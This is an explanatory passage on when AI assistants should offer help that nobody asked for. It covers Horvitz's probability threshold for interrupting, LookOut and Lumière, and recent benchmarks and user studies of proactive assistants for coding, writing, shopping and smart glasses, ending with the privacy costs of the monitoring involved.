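It makes more sense to confirm once, just before an action that is hard to reverse, and to include the details that matter: "Lisbon, Thursday, one passenger, €140, non-refundable. Shall I book it?" A bare "Shall I go ahead?" is much weaker, because a user who has just switched to Thursday will assume the assistant has switched too. If any of those details changes after the user says yes, the assistant needs to ask again before paying.

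## Deciding whether to speak without being asked

The trip-planning user still believes that Portugal doesn't use the euro and is about to exchange money unnecessarily. They haven't asked about currency, so an assistant that only answers requests would let them do it. Correcting them would be a proactive contribution, meaning help, a comment or an action that the user did not ask for at that moment.

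Even if the assistant is right about the currency, speaking may be a mistake. The user may be joking, may have already noticed the error, or may be dictating a message and not want to lose their place. So the assistant has to estimate how likely the user is to want the help, and it needs a rule for how high that probability must be before it speaks.

### How likely is likely enough

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out such a rule in 1999. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gives each of four outcomes a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. *A* means that the assistant acts, *G* means that the user has the goal it would help with, and ¬ means "not":

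| | User wants the help | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant helps | *u*(*A*, *G*) | *u*(*A*, ¬*G*) |
| Assistant does nothing | *u*(¬*A*, *G*) | *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) |

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help, given what the assistant has observed. The expected utilities are:

- Helping: *p* × *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*A*, ¬*G*)
- Doing nothing: *p* × *u*(¬*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*)

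Only the differences within each column matter. Call the gain from wanted help *B* = *u*(*A*, *G*) − *u*(¬*A*, *G*), and the cost of unwanted help *C* = *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) − *u*(*A*, ¬*G*). Helping is better when *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which puts the threshold at

*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If wanted help gains 2 points and unwanted help loses 3, the assistant should help when it is more than 60% sure the user wants it. If the user is busy and unwanted help would lose 8 points, the assistant should be more than 80% sure.

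The gain can change too. Horvitz points out that missing a chance to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. If the gain rises from 2 to 6 while the cost stays at 3, the threshold falls to 33%. The euro remark matters more if the user is on the way to the bank than if the trip is months away.

Waiting briefly can keep most of the benefit of speaking and avoid much of the harm. If the harm is 8 for interrupting mid-sentence but only 3 for speaking after the user finishes, waiting lowers the threshold from 80% to 60%. The assistant can hold the correction about the euro for those few seconds, but it should interrupt to warn the user about a payment they are confirming.

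Horvitz tried out these ideas in LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email software. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule a meeting. If the probability was high enough, it opened the calendar and filled in the appointment.

Horvitz also recorded how long several people read a message before opening the calendar themselves. The delay grew with the length of the message and then levelled off, and LookOut delayed its offers to match.

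### Offering before acting

An assistant can also ask whether the user wants help. This differs from a clarifying question about a request, because the user may not want the conversation at all. Asking is usually less annoying than giving unwanted help, but less useful than giving help the user wants.

Suppose asking gains 1.5 when the user wants help and costs 1 when they don't, while helping directly gains 2 or costs 3, as before. The single threshold of 60% then splits in two:

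- Asking beats doing nothing when 1.5*p* > 1 − *p*, so above 40%.
- Helping directly beats asking when the extra gain of 0.5 outweighs the extra cost of 2, so above 80%.

Between 40% and 80%, the assistant should ask. In a university course on interaction design, Mutlu calls the three options act, ask and wait, and recommends that a single system switch between them as the situation changes.

LookOut offered help through an animated character that could speak and listen. If the user said "go away", the character nodded and disappeared. If the user didn't respond, it stopped waiting after a time that depended on how likely they were to want help, and it stayed longer if it heard "hmmm".

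Someone has to choose the utilities that go into the formula. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. The thresholds are probably easier for most people to set, because it is hard to put a number on the harm an interruption does.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

LookOut followed a larger Microsoft project, Lumière, which began in 1993. *The Lumiere Project*, a 1998 paper by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, describes models that applied Bayes' rule to a person's background, actions and queries to infer what they needed while using an office program. The models accounted for changes in the user's goals over time.

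Lumière estimated how likely the user was to need help with different things and, separately, how likely they were not to mind being interrupted with that help. A program can be sure that someone is struggling with a chart but also fairly sure that they want to work it out alone.

The prototypes also let users control the threshold. *Lumiere Project* describes a slider, shown with every piece of unrequested advice, that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The advice appeared in a small window, and the user could keep typing in their document while it was open. If the user ignored the advice, the window's title changed to "Sorry for the Bother..." and the window closed.

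Microsoft used part of this work in Office 97's Office Assistant, best known for its animated paperclip. The Bayesian models interpreted what users needed, but only when users asked for help. Simpler rules determined when the character should appear uninvited with a tip. According to Horvitz, when the researchers heard of this plan, they worried that the tips would distract people.

The Office Assistant's poor reputation is therefore weak evidence against weighing the benefits and drawbacks of interrupting, since the product didn't use that method. Lumière's own method might still have failed. Horvitz led the research that Microsoft left out of the product, and the millions of people who used Office never tried the prototypes.

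### Rare needs and false alarms

People don't want help most of the time, and this makes even an accurate detector unreliable. Suppose a user wants help at 5% of the moments when an assistant considers speaking. The assistant detects 80% of those moments and raises a false alarm at 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 moments:

- The user wants help at 50, and the assistant speaks at 40 of them.
- The user doesn't want help at 950, and the assistant speaks at 95 of them.

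The assistant speaks 135 times, and its help is unwanted 95 of those times, or about 70%. If wanted help scores 2 points and unwanted help loses 3, the total is (40 × 2) − (95 × 3) = −205. The user would be better off with an assistant that never spoke, which would score 0.

If the assistant is still to detect 80% of needs, it would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 2.8% to be right 60% of the times it speaks without being asked. With a busy user it should be right 80% of the time, which would require a false alarm rate of about 1%.

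A detector can overestimate the chance that a user wants help if people want help more often in its training data than in real use. Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If a detector trained on an even mix like this gives a 90% chance that the user wants help, the true chance is about 32% when people want help 5% of the time. Developers can correct for this if they know how often real users want help, and LookOut could keep learning from its user's own email.

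Checking less often helps too. An assistant that decides every second whether to speak has 3,600 chances an hour to make a mistake. It has far fewer if it considers speaking only when the user finishes a task or says something that appears to be false. The user is also more likely to want help at those moments.

### Predicting when someone will turn to an AI

In many current designs, the assistant first decides whether to help and then works out how. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests these two stages separately, using more than 500 hours of computer use by volunteers, mostly students. Software took a screenshot every second and recorded which application was open.

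In the first stage, a model receives the last five minutes of activity and outputs yes or no for whether the person needs help now. In the second, it writes the help it would offer. The benchmark treats the moments when people turned to an AI system as the moments of need, and compares the model's offer with what they then asked for.

These are the results for four models that received instructions but no special training. I​n this test set about half of the moments were real needs, as the published scores imply, and the false-alarm rates follow from that:

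| Model | Needs detected | False alarms | Timing decisions correct | Type of help correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 52% | 64.4% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 93.4% | 75% | 59.3% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.7% | 71% | 57.3% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 86% | 54.9% | 28.4% |

GPT-4o-mini did hardly better than a system that always offered help, which would get half of the timing decisions right. If people wanted help only 5% of the time and DeepSeek's rates stayed the same, more than nine in ten of its offers would be unwanted. DeepSeek would probably do somewhat better in practice, because Tang and colleagues deliberately chose moments without a need that resembled moments with one.

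Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. It made one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so cautious that the share of needs it detected fell from 94.4% to 17.1%. In simple situations, models tended to predict problems the user might have later instead of assessing what the user needed now.

Training Llama on 741 examples of real behaviour from the recordings raised its timing accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0%, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62.1%. Even so, the better version's scores imply false alarms at nearly half of the moments when nobody needed help.

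Synthetic examples fall short perhaps partly because people's requests come in bursts. Tang and colleagues measured this on a scale where random timing scores about 0 and extreme clustering scores 1. The real requests scored 0.787. When a language model chose when to ask for help from the same set of possible times, its choices scored only 0.166. An assistant could therefore treat a recent request as evidence that another will follow soon.

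However, the benchmark counts a need only if the person turned to an AI, so it misses help that people didn't know they wanted. A model would get no credit for correcting the user who is wrong about the euro, because that user wouldn't have asked.

### Finding something worth saying first

Another weakness of deciding when to help before deciding how is that the assistant must judge whether speaking is worthwhile before it has worked out what to say. It may correctly detect that someone is stuck and then offer useless help.

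In the Inner Thoughts design, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, the assistant forms candidate thoughts during the conversation and scores them before it decides whether to speak. While the user talks about Lisbon, for example, the candidates might be that Portugal uses the euro, that the trams get crowded, and that Wednesday fares are often lower. The first should score highest because it is the only one that would prevent a mistake.

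In Horvitz's terms, this makes the gain *B* depend on a particular remark. It also lets the assistant save a good remark for a pause, or drop it if the user makes the same point first.

A language model can nearly always generate something to say, and each candidate remark is another chance for a false alarm. If an assistant considers 20 worthless remarks and each has an independent 2% chance of scoring high enough to be spoken, the chance that at least one passes is about 33%. The score required to speak therefore has to rise with the number of candidates. Generating and scoring them also takes computing power, most of it used on remarks the user never hears.

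Assistants that watch video face a similar choice after every frame. Some compute a score and reply when it passes a threshold that developers set by hand. A bad threshold can leave them permanently silent or make them repeat themselves. Others have the language model write either a reply or the words "NO REPLY" after every frame or two. This removes the threshold, but also the easy way to adjust how readily the assistant speaks.

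### Forecasting the result of staying silent

Horvitz's rule gives doing nothing its own utilities, but a model may treat silence as merely the absence of a good idea. Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *See, Foresee, Act*, built a shop assistant that predicts what will happen if it leaves the customer alone. Their system, PIWM, works in three steps:

1. From a few video frames, it describes what the customer is doing and infers what they want and how close they are to buying.
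2. It forecasts the result of each of five actions: greeting the customer, asking about their needs, giving information, recommending a product, or holding back. Each forecast includes the customer's next state, the likely benefit and the risk.
3. It compares the forecasts and chooses an action.

Suppose a customer is looking back and forth between two products. An assistant that recommends one might narrow the choice but could seem pushy. If it stays silent, the customer can keep comparing, but their questions go unanswered. In a similar example from the training material, the preferred action was to ask what the customer was looking for.

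With forecasts, the system chose the preferred action in 63.65% of 509 test cases, compared with 45.38% without them. Withholding only the forecast for staying silent erased nearly all of that gain, reducing the score to 47.94%, even though the instructions still listed silence as an option. Part of the drop may have come from giving the model an incomplete comparison, since the other four actions still had forecasts.

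The approach also depended on a detailed description of the scene. When Zhang and colleagues removed the notes on the customer's gaze, posture and handling of products, and kept only the inferred intentions, accuracy fell to 27.70%, compared with 20% for choosing at random.

PIWM is built on a small model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two larger general models, scored higher on the same cases, with 68.96% and 69.74%. The experiment is therefore evidence that forecasting helps this small model, but it doesn't show that a large one needs it.

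The preferred actions are also mostly synthetic. Language models followed rules drawn from retail and consumer research to write the expected consequences, and sales experts reviewed the examples. Nobody observed what real customers did after the assistant spoke or kept quiet. A shop may value an interruption that leads to a sale more than the customer does, and the four utilities in Horvitz's rule can describe either the shop's interests or the customer's. Zhang and colleagues accept that increasing a customer's intention to buy is not a substitute for the customer's welfare.

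### Learning how much help one person wants

People differ in how much interruption they will tolerate, so no single threshold for speaking suits everyone. But a new assistant has no information about its user, and a few badly timed remarks may lead the user to switch it off. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* by training an assistant on simulated people before real people used it.

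The dataset is built on 1,000 fictional adults whose ages, jobs and other details follow US census data. GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each adult and simulated their reactions to an assistant's offers. The resulting dataset has about 100,000 examples, which record whether the person welcomed the offer, why, and what the assistant should have said. The preferences fall into five kinds: when to interrupt, which subjects matter, how much the assistant may do alone, how it should talk, and how its behaviour should change with the setting.

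A model with 3 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, learned from these examples. It then adapts to its user without further training. The user can accept, reject or ignore each offer, rate it on each kind of preference, or explain what they would have liked. The software calculates the difference between the model's internal activity when it processes the rejected response and when it processes the user's explanation. Adding a little of this difference to the model's later activity shifts the model towards what the user wants. The effect of old feedback fades unless new feedback supports it.

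Xuan and colleagues measured timing as the share of possible moments at which the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matched the simulated user's wishes:

| Version | Timing score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.140 |
| Trained only to imitate good responses | 0.393 |
| Trained on the five kinds of preference | 0.817 |
| The same, with adjustment of internal activity | about 0.88 |
| The same, with conventional training on each user's feedback | 0.896 |

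The untrained model scored 0.140 on a yes-or-no choice, which is much worse than tossing a coin. Reversing every decision would give 0.860, higher than the score of the version trained on preferences. Unless many of the untrained model's answers were unusable, much of the improvement may come from learning how often these personas accept an offer, rather than which offers they accept.

Adapting to the individual added about 0.06, which is a fairer measure of what personal feedback contributes. The same kind of simulated user supplied the training data and judged the results, so the gain could be smaller with real people. In a study, 34 people also favoured the personalised assistant, but they were judging storyboards and weren't interrupted during their own work.

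### Help the user requested in advance

An assistant can most easily tell whether a user wants to be interrupted when the user has said so beforehand. If the user has said "Stop me if I'm wrong," the assistant already knows most of what it needs to decide whether to correct the mistake about the euro. The correction is still proactive, because the user isn't asking for it at that moment, but the assistant no longer has to guess whether the user welcomes corrections in general.

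An assistant told to correct the user's mistakes still has to recognise when the instruction applies. Here, *p* is mainly the probability that the user has made a mistake that matters. "Tuesday, no, Wednesday" contains a wrong day but needs no correction, because the user has already fixed it. The user may also have meant the instruction only for a language lesson that ended ten minutes ago.

Announcements often call an assistant proactive when the user has asked it to interrupt. Thinking Machines describes its model as capable of proactive interjections, but its examples include "interrupt when I say something wrong" and "tell me when I've written a bug in my code", which are both requests from the user.

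A system that relies on an audio turn detector can't carry out many such requests. If the user says "count my push-ups", it may answer "Sure thing!" and then stay silent, because it replies only when a spoken turn ends. TML-Interaction-Small, which also takes in video, can start speaking when something changes in the video.

Thinking Machines tested this with three main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Who created it | Example or task | What silence scores |
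|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSpeak | Thinking Machines | Remind the user to breathe in and out every four seconds | 0 |
| CueSpeak | Thinking Machines | Supply the right word whenever the user slips into another language | 0 |
| ProactiveVideoQA | University and Huawei researchers | Answer a question when the answer appears in a video | 25 out of 100 |

In Thinking Machines' own two tests, a language model grades the response and gives credit only if it has the right meaning and comes at the right time. The third test adapts a benchmark for video models from *ProactiveVideoQA* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2025). Thinking Machines read the question aloud, muted the video and told the model being tested to stay quiet until it could answer.

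The company reports that no existing model could meaningfully perform any of these tasks, and presents TML-Interaction-Small as a new kind of system that can. GPT-Realtime-2 and the other models the company tried stayed silent or gave wrong answers. They did no better at counting repeated exercises or saying "start" and "stop" as someone in a video began and finished an action. The comparison dates from May 2026, two months before OpenAI released GPT-Live.

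A model that stays silent scores 25 out of 100 on ProactiveVideoQA, so scores can mislead readers who assume silence earns zero. A model that scored 40 would have gained only 15 of the 75 points available above silence. The benchmark also penalises wrong answers, so a model can't expect to gain points by speaking at random.

CueSpeak also favours full-duplex models by design. To get full marks on its examples, a model must talk while the user is talking, which a turn-based system can't do however well it understands the request. This is a fair test of simultaneous speech, but a poor way to compare how well systems judge what is worth saying.

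More importantly, every example in TimeSpeak and CueSpeak has one response the model should give. A good score shows that a model can speak on cue, but it shows little about how often the model would interrupt during an hour with no cue. In all three benchmarks, the user's instruction comes first, so none of them tests whether a model can tell when someone would welcome help they haven't requested.

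### Hints, notifications, speech and actions

An assistant that decides to help must also choose how. The options differ in how much attention they demand and how easily the user can ignore them:

| Form | Correcting the mistake about the euro | If the user doesn't want it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | A small mark beside "change money" in the trip notes | They ignore it | They may never see it |
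| Notification | A message on screen: "Portugal uses the euro" | They read it and dismiss it | Too many, and they turn them all off |
| Speech | "Portugal does use the euro, by the way" | They lose their train of thought | They can't skim it or put it off |
| Action | Deleting "change money" from the to-do list | They must notice and undo it | It may rest on a misunderstanding |

The assistant can be less sure that the user wants help if it speaks in a less demanding form, such as a hint. Suppose a hint gains only 1 when the user wants help, because they may miss it, but loses just 0.2 when they don't. The hint is then worth showing whenever the assistant is more than 17% sure that the user wants help.

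Hints can make even the detector that was wrong 70% of the time useful. Over the same 1,000 moments, its 40 correct and 95 mistaken hints would have a net value of 40 − 19 = 21, compared with −205 if it spoke. Developers with an imperfect detector may therefore gain more by making offers quieter than by slightly improving the model. But the calculation assumes that each hint has the same effect, and people who see mostly useless hints soon stop looking at them.

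One LookOut setting put a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted, and users could point at the icon to see what it proposed. LookOut also did less when it was less certain. If a message mentioned a meeting "later in the week", it showed that week in the calendar instead of guessing a day, so the user was close to the right place even when LookOut wasn't exactly right.

Speech is harder to make unobtrusive than a hint on a screen. It takes time and can overlap with what the user is saying, so a spoken offer needs the same turn-taking skills as an ordinary reply. On a phone call, where the assistant has no screen for hints, the nearest equivalent is to let the user finish and then ask, "Can I mention something about the money?" The question takes two seconds, and the user can say no.

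## What happens when assistants help unasked in work and daily life

Horvitz's threshold for speaking depends on how much harm an unwanted interruption does, which designers usually have to guess. Research on office work gives some idea of that harm. More recent trials have tested whether programmers, writers, game players and others use unrequested help, and how they feel about it.

### What interruptions cost people at work

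Interruptions don't always slow people down. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people finished interrupted tasks in less time than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. Mark and colleagues think people compensate for interruptions by working faster. But people who were interrupted also felt more stress, frustration and time pressure, and put in more effort, which a company would miss if it measured only speed and quality.

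The experiment found that the context of an interruption didn't matter. An assistant therefore can't assume that a remark is harmless just because it concerns the task at hand. The remark also has to be useful enough to justify the strain.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that after an interruption, software developers spend significant time rebuilding their train of thought and make more errors. This is consistent with the faster finishing times, because someone can lose time getting back into a task and then hurry through the rest.

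Some moments are better than others for offering unasked help. In 2005, Shamsi Iqbal, Brian Bailey and two colleagues found that mental workload drops at the boundary between one part of a task and the next. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, argue that programmers reach such a boundary when they commit code, which means saving a finished set of changes to the project's history. They no longer have to keep those changes in mind and have attention to spare.

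### Waiting for a natural break

Kuo and colleagues tested this idea at JetBrains, which makes software for programmers. They built ProAIDE, a feature of the company's Fleet code editor that suggests improvements to code. Seven developers tried an early version and recommended that it also offer advice later in their work, such as after a commit. One explained that they write code first and optimise it afterwards.

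The finished version offered help when the developer gave the AI an unclear instruction, rejected an edit it had proposed, or committed their changes. It showed a small notice that the developer could open, dismiss or ignore.

Fifteen professional developers used ProAIDE on their own projects for five days, and it made 229 offers of help. They opened 52% of the offers made after a commit, 46% of those after an unclear instruction, and 31% of those after a rejected edit. They actively dismissed 62% of the offers made after a rejected edit, and one developer said these felt "like advertisement".

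Timing may not be the whole explanation, because the offers themselves differed. After a commit, ProAIDE offered to review the work, while after a rejected edit it offered more of what the developer had just turned down. The difference between commits and unclear instructions is too small to mean much, given only 35 offers in the second group.

The rates stayed steady over the five days, but the number of computers in use fell from 18 to 8. If the developers who disliked the offers stopped using the editor, the rates among those who remained would look better than the rates for the whole group.

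A pause in someone's work is a less reliable sign of a good time to offer help than a commit. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 employees of a large software company spent a week using a text editor with AI "partners" that could comment as they wrote. The employees chose what to write, and there was no comparison group.

A partner could step in when the writer paused for five seconds, finished a sentence or selected some text. It appeared as a small tag beside the draft. Writers could ignore the tag, open it to read a suggestion, or go further and have the AI change the text:

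| What the writer had just done | Offers | Ignored | Opened only | Had the AI change the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| Finished a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected some text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

Someone who stops typing may be stuck or thinking about what to write next. End-of-turn detection has the same problem with silence. Selecting text is much closer to a request, because the writer has picked out something to work on.

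### How often is too often

In *Need Help?* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues varied how persistently an assistant made suggestions. They had 65 students solve Python problems in a web editor. Each student spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three proactive assistants.

The standard proactive assistant made a suggestion once the student had been idle for five seconds and at least 20 seconds had passed since its last suggestion or the student's last use of the chat. If the student started typing before a suggestion was ready, the assistant dropped that suggestion. The assistant offered help immediately when a program produced an error. Each suggestion appeared as a one-sentence summary that the student could expand.

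Another version could also preview a suggestion as changes to the student's code. The persistent version had no preview and cut the 20-second wait to five seconds. It also showed more suggestions at once and lacked some of the prompts that guided the standard version.

| Version | Minimum wait | Suggestions at a time | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
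| Standard | 20 s | 3 | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 20 s | 3 | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 5 s | 5 | 11.6% | 47% |

The "tests" are automatic checks of whether the code works. The persistent version improved students' results about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half of its users preferred it to the chatbot, and some called it distracting or annoying. As in the experiment by Mark and colleagues, people's performance indicated little about how they felt.

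Students with the persistent version opened more suggestions per task than those with the standard one (9.5 vs. 6.4) but copied fewer of them (2.1 vs. 3.1). These differences could be due to chance, and only about 20 students used each version. The persistent version also differed in several ways, so the shorter wait may not be the only reason students disliked it.

Log data from working programmers point in the same direction. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that accepted suggestions tended to come after longer intervals than rejected ones. That doesn't prove longer intervals make people more receptive. Developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past were also more likely to accept new ones, so some of the pattern may reflect who was using the tool.

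PEARL is an assistant for Parallel, a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. It had no minimum wait and commented every time the player added a link between two parts of the puzzle. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) had ten people with computer science degrees play for 20 minutes with PEARL and 20 minutes with a tool that shows other players' solutions.

Four of the ten players objected to the interruptions. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked PEARL's explanations when they had asked for them. One player complained of getting feedback after every change, "even though you haven't finished your updates". At least five players minimised or abandoned PEARL while playing.

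Players also found PEARL more frustrating than the other tool, rating their frustration 56.5 versus 43.2 on a standard workload questionnaire. But the interruptions may not explain the whole difference. Three players found some of PEARL's responses generic or repetitive. Another trusted PEARL less after it commented on an object they had already removed.

The number of offers matters less when they are easy to ignore. In the writing study, the partners made roughly one offer a minute. Writers ignored most of these offers but still rated the partners 7.9 out of 10 for timeliness and 8.1 for helpfulness, on average.

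### Making help easy to ignore

The writing partners' tags resembled the hints that LookOut could show instead of acting. Each tag appeared at the side of the screen and faded after 15 seconds, so a writer could decline the offer by continuing to type. One participant liked that the tags disappeared when they weren't wanted.

Writers created 54 partners and gave each one a role and a condition for stepping in. One writer, for example, set one up to provide information about Indian customers whenever the draft discussed India. When a writer paused or finished a sentence, a language model judged whether the condition applied, based on the draft and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes.

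Setting conditions in advance gives the system better evidence of what the writer wants, but the writer has to predict what will be useful. Writers used 35 of the 54 partners in only one session each. One writer also described wanting a partner to appear at a point when none did.

Each suggestion acknowledged what the writer was doing and then asked a question. Writers generally preferred questions to instructions because questions left the decision to them. But a question is little use to someone who doesn't know the answer. As one participant put it, "you actually have to tell me what I missed". Similarly, if the assistant asked the trip-planning user "Have you thought about currency?", they wouldn't learn from the question that Portugal uses the euro.

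Pu and colleagues found that people were less disrupted by an assistant when they could follow what it was doing. Eighteen participants tried three versions of a programming assistant:

- The basic version responded only to requests.
- A proactive version also sent messages and edited code without being asked, mostly at task boundaries.
- A more visible version added a cursor that showed where the AI was working, and let people hold conversations attached to particular lines of code.

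People understood the AI's responses faster with the plain proactive version than with the basic one, but the proactive version disrupted their work and left them less aware of what the AI was doing. The visible version significantly reduced both problems. It added both a cursor and the new kind of conversation, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

Even so, participants disagreed about whether they wanted an AI to take so much initiative. Many liked being free to focus on the overall design, while some felt they no longer understood their own code well enough to maintain it.

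People also want different amounts of help. One of the JetBrains developers wanted a review after every commit, while another found it annoying to keep dismissing offers. Some students who used Chen and colleagues' assistants asked for a way to turn the suggestions off or make them less frequent. PEARL had such a switch, but the unrequested advice was on by default, and half the players still minimised or abandoned the tool.

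### Whether the help improves the work

The increase of 12 to 18% in tests passed is the clearest evidence that unrequested help can improve people's work. But the proactive assistants could read the student's code, and the ordinary chatbot they were compared with couldn't, which led one student to call it "pretty useless". Some of the gain may therefore have come from access to the code rather than from the assistant speaking first. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test an assistant that can read the code but waits for a request.

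The instructions told students to write tests for their programs. On the tasks where this mattered most, 33.3% did so with a proactive assistant, compared with 13.3% with the chatbot. This difference is harder to explain by access to the code alone. Students who forgot about the tests, or hoped to skip them, had no reason to ask the chatbot for help, but a suggestion from a proactive assistant could remind them.

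Pu and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because their basic version was the same system without its proactive features. They found that people understood the AI's responses faster with those features, which doesn't mean the resulting code was better.

Kuo and colleagues reported a similar gain. Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to code that ProAIDE had offered unasked, and 101 seconds when they had started the conversation. But when developers asked for help, 42% of ProAIDE's responses were example snippets that they had to adapt, compared with 15% when it offered help unasked. The rest were mostly patches that they could apply with a click.

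The measurement also covered only code that developers accepted or copied, so it left out the time they spent on offers they didn't use, where much of the harm from unwanted help would appear.

About two-thirds of developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% considered the suggestions reliable, and fewer than half felt comfortable accepting them. Several complained that the AI didn't understand the reasons behind their code. For example, one had repeated some code on purpose because the program needed it.

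### Detecting when someone is struggling

People don't always ask for help when they need it. In online surveys, often fewer than 10% of respondents use optional explanations, according to research reviewed in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*. In that paper, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) tried to detect difficulty from people's bodies and behaviour instead of waiting for them to ask.

Thirty-two participants answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Sensors on two fingers measured the skin's electrical activity, which changes with arousal, and software tracked how the mouse moved and hovered. The system used these signals and the known difficulty of each question to estimate how overloaded the person was. If the estimate passed a threshold, a pop-up offered help. Participants who accepted could select any part of the question for a small language model to explain.

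The threshold changed after every question. If someone answered wrongly without an offer of help, it fell sharply, so the system would step in sooner next time. If someone declined help and then answered correctly, it rose sharply. Liu and colleagues compared this rule with one that changed the threshold at random and one that moved it in the opposite direction. The explanations came from the same model each time. Each participant answered 20 questions under each rule:

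| How the threshold changed | Correct answers | Offers per 20 questions | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the person's needs | 62% | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| At random | 55% | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| In the wrong direction | 51% | 11.5 | 6.0 |

The 21% improvement in accuracy that Liu and colleagues report is a rise of 21 percentage points from an initial calibration round, when participants got 41% right. Accuracy also rose 14 points from that round when the threshold changed at random, so the benefit of better timing was closer to 7 points.

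Part of that benefit may have come from getting more help, since participants accepted about three more offers with the responsive rule than with the random one. But the higher acceptance rate suggests that the offers also came at better moments. After each question, participants said whether they had needed help. On average, the responsive system missed 21% of the cases where they had, compared with 43% for the random one.

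In this study, the responsive version led to better performance, and participants also preferred it. They rated it as more efficient, more dependable and more concerned with their interests, and said it took less effort. They liked it even though it offered help on most questions, whereas the students and game players disliked frequent suggestions. The questions were hard enough that people often wanted help, so frequent offers were less likely to annoy them.

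This method would be difficult to use elsewhere. The system needed the right answer to each question to adjust its threshold, and an assistant helping someone write a report has no such definite answers to learn from. The method would also be a poor fit for surveys that measure what people know, because its help changes their answers.

### Help throughout the day

Away from a computer, an assistant can't use commits or finished sentences to time its help. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a system for smart glasses and a phone that tries to judge from the wearer's surroundings when to help. ProAgent, which is separate from ProAgentBench, might show the next train time as the wearer approaches a station, or compare prices as they examine a product.

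Using the camera constantly would drain the battery, so ProAgent monitors sound, movement and location all the time but takes frequent pictures only when something suggests the wearer may soon need help. A model then decides whether to offer help and which tools to use, such as a timetable or a price search.

To test ProAgent, 20 people recorded 92 hours of daily life, then watched their recordings and marked the periods when they would have accepted help. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average, so this kind of help doesn't need to come as quickly as a spoken reply. ProAgent took an average of 4.5 seconds to reason about a situation, which is too slow for conversation but fast enough for tasks such as helping someone choose lunch.

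ProAgent's decisions about when to help were up to 27.7% more accurate than those of the systems Yang and colleagues compared it with. It has a final filter that holds back some of its offers, for instance when the wearer doesn't seem to be focusing on anything. In a separate experiment without the filter, ProAgent displayed nearly twice as many reminders, yet its overall detection score barely changed. A developer who tracked only that score could therefore miss a large increase in interruptions.

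The same 20 people then rated the help that ProAgent generated from recorded situations. At least 85% said the timing was appropriate, and 75% said the content was useful. The same share said the help wasn't intrusive, and the rest were neutral. Most (85%) were willing to use the system in daily life.

However, the participants judged the offers afterwards, from a recording. A badly timed reminder couldn't interrupt them then, so their intrusiveness ratings are probably too favourable. Also, 90% had never used a proactive assistant, so they had little experience on which to base predictions about daily use.

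These participants disliked it when an assistant asked whether they needed help. They preferred facts they could use, such as an arrival time or a discount. The writers liked their writing partners' questions, but those questions contained an idea about the draft, while "Do you need help?" interrupts users without giving them anything useful.

Preferences also varied here, with some people wanting price comparisons only for expensive products. ProAgent can learn such preferences from spoken feedback. For example, if a wearer says they don't care about the timetable at a particular bus stop, it can save that preference along with the location. Using feedback this way reduced unnecessary offers by 5.8%.

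The longest of these trials lasted about a week, and people spent as little as 20 minutes with some assistants. Most participants were students, programmers or other people who already used AI. Novelty could make the assistants look either worse or better than they would after longer use. Some students preferred the ordinary chatbot partly because they already knew how to use it, and in the writing study, satisfaction rose by about a third of a point out of ten with each session. But people may also tolerate interruptions at first that would irritate them after a few months.

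### What the assistant has to monitor

Better timing often requires closer monitoring. The writing partners tracked people's keystrokes, and the survey system took readings from their skin. ProAgent needs data on where the wearer is, what they are looking at and what people nearby are saying. The wearer can agree to this, but the people nearby usually haven't.

Yang and colleagues propose two protections. ProAgent can run on the wearer's own devices or a nearby computer, so recordings don't have to go to a company's servers. The glasses could also use a light or a sound to alert bystanders to recording.

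Neither offers much protection. The prototype uses Google services to turn the wearer's coordinates into place names, so Google receives their location even if the video never leaves the device. Searching for a price or a train time also reveals something about what the wearer is doing to an outside company. A light can alert bystanders to the recording, but it doesn't give them a way to refuse, and someone sitting opposite the wearer on a train may have nowhere else to go. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice or understand the signal.

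An assistant that uses signals from the body to detect when an employee is overloaded could share that information with their manager as easily as it offers help. The employee might reasonably prefer an assistant that doesn't collect these signals, even if it offers help at worse times.

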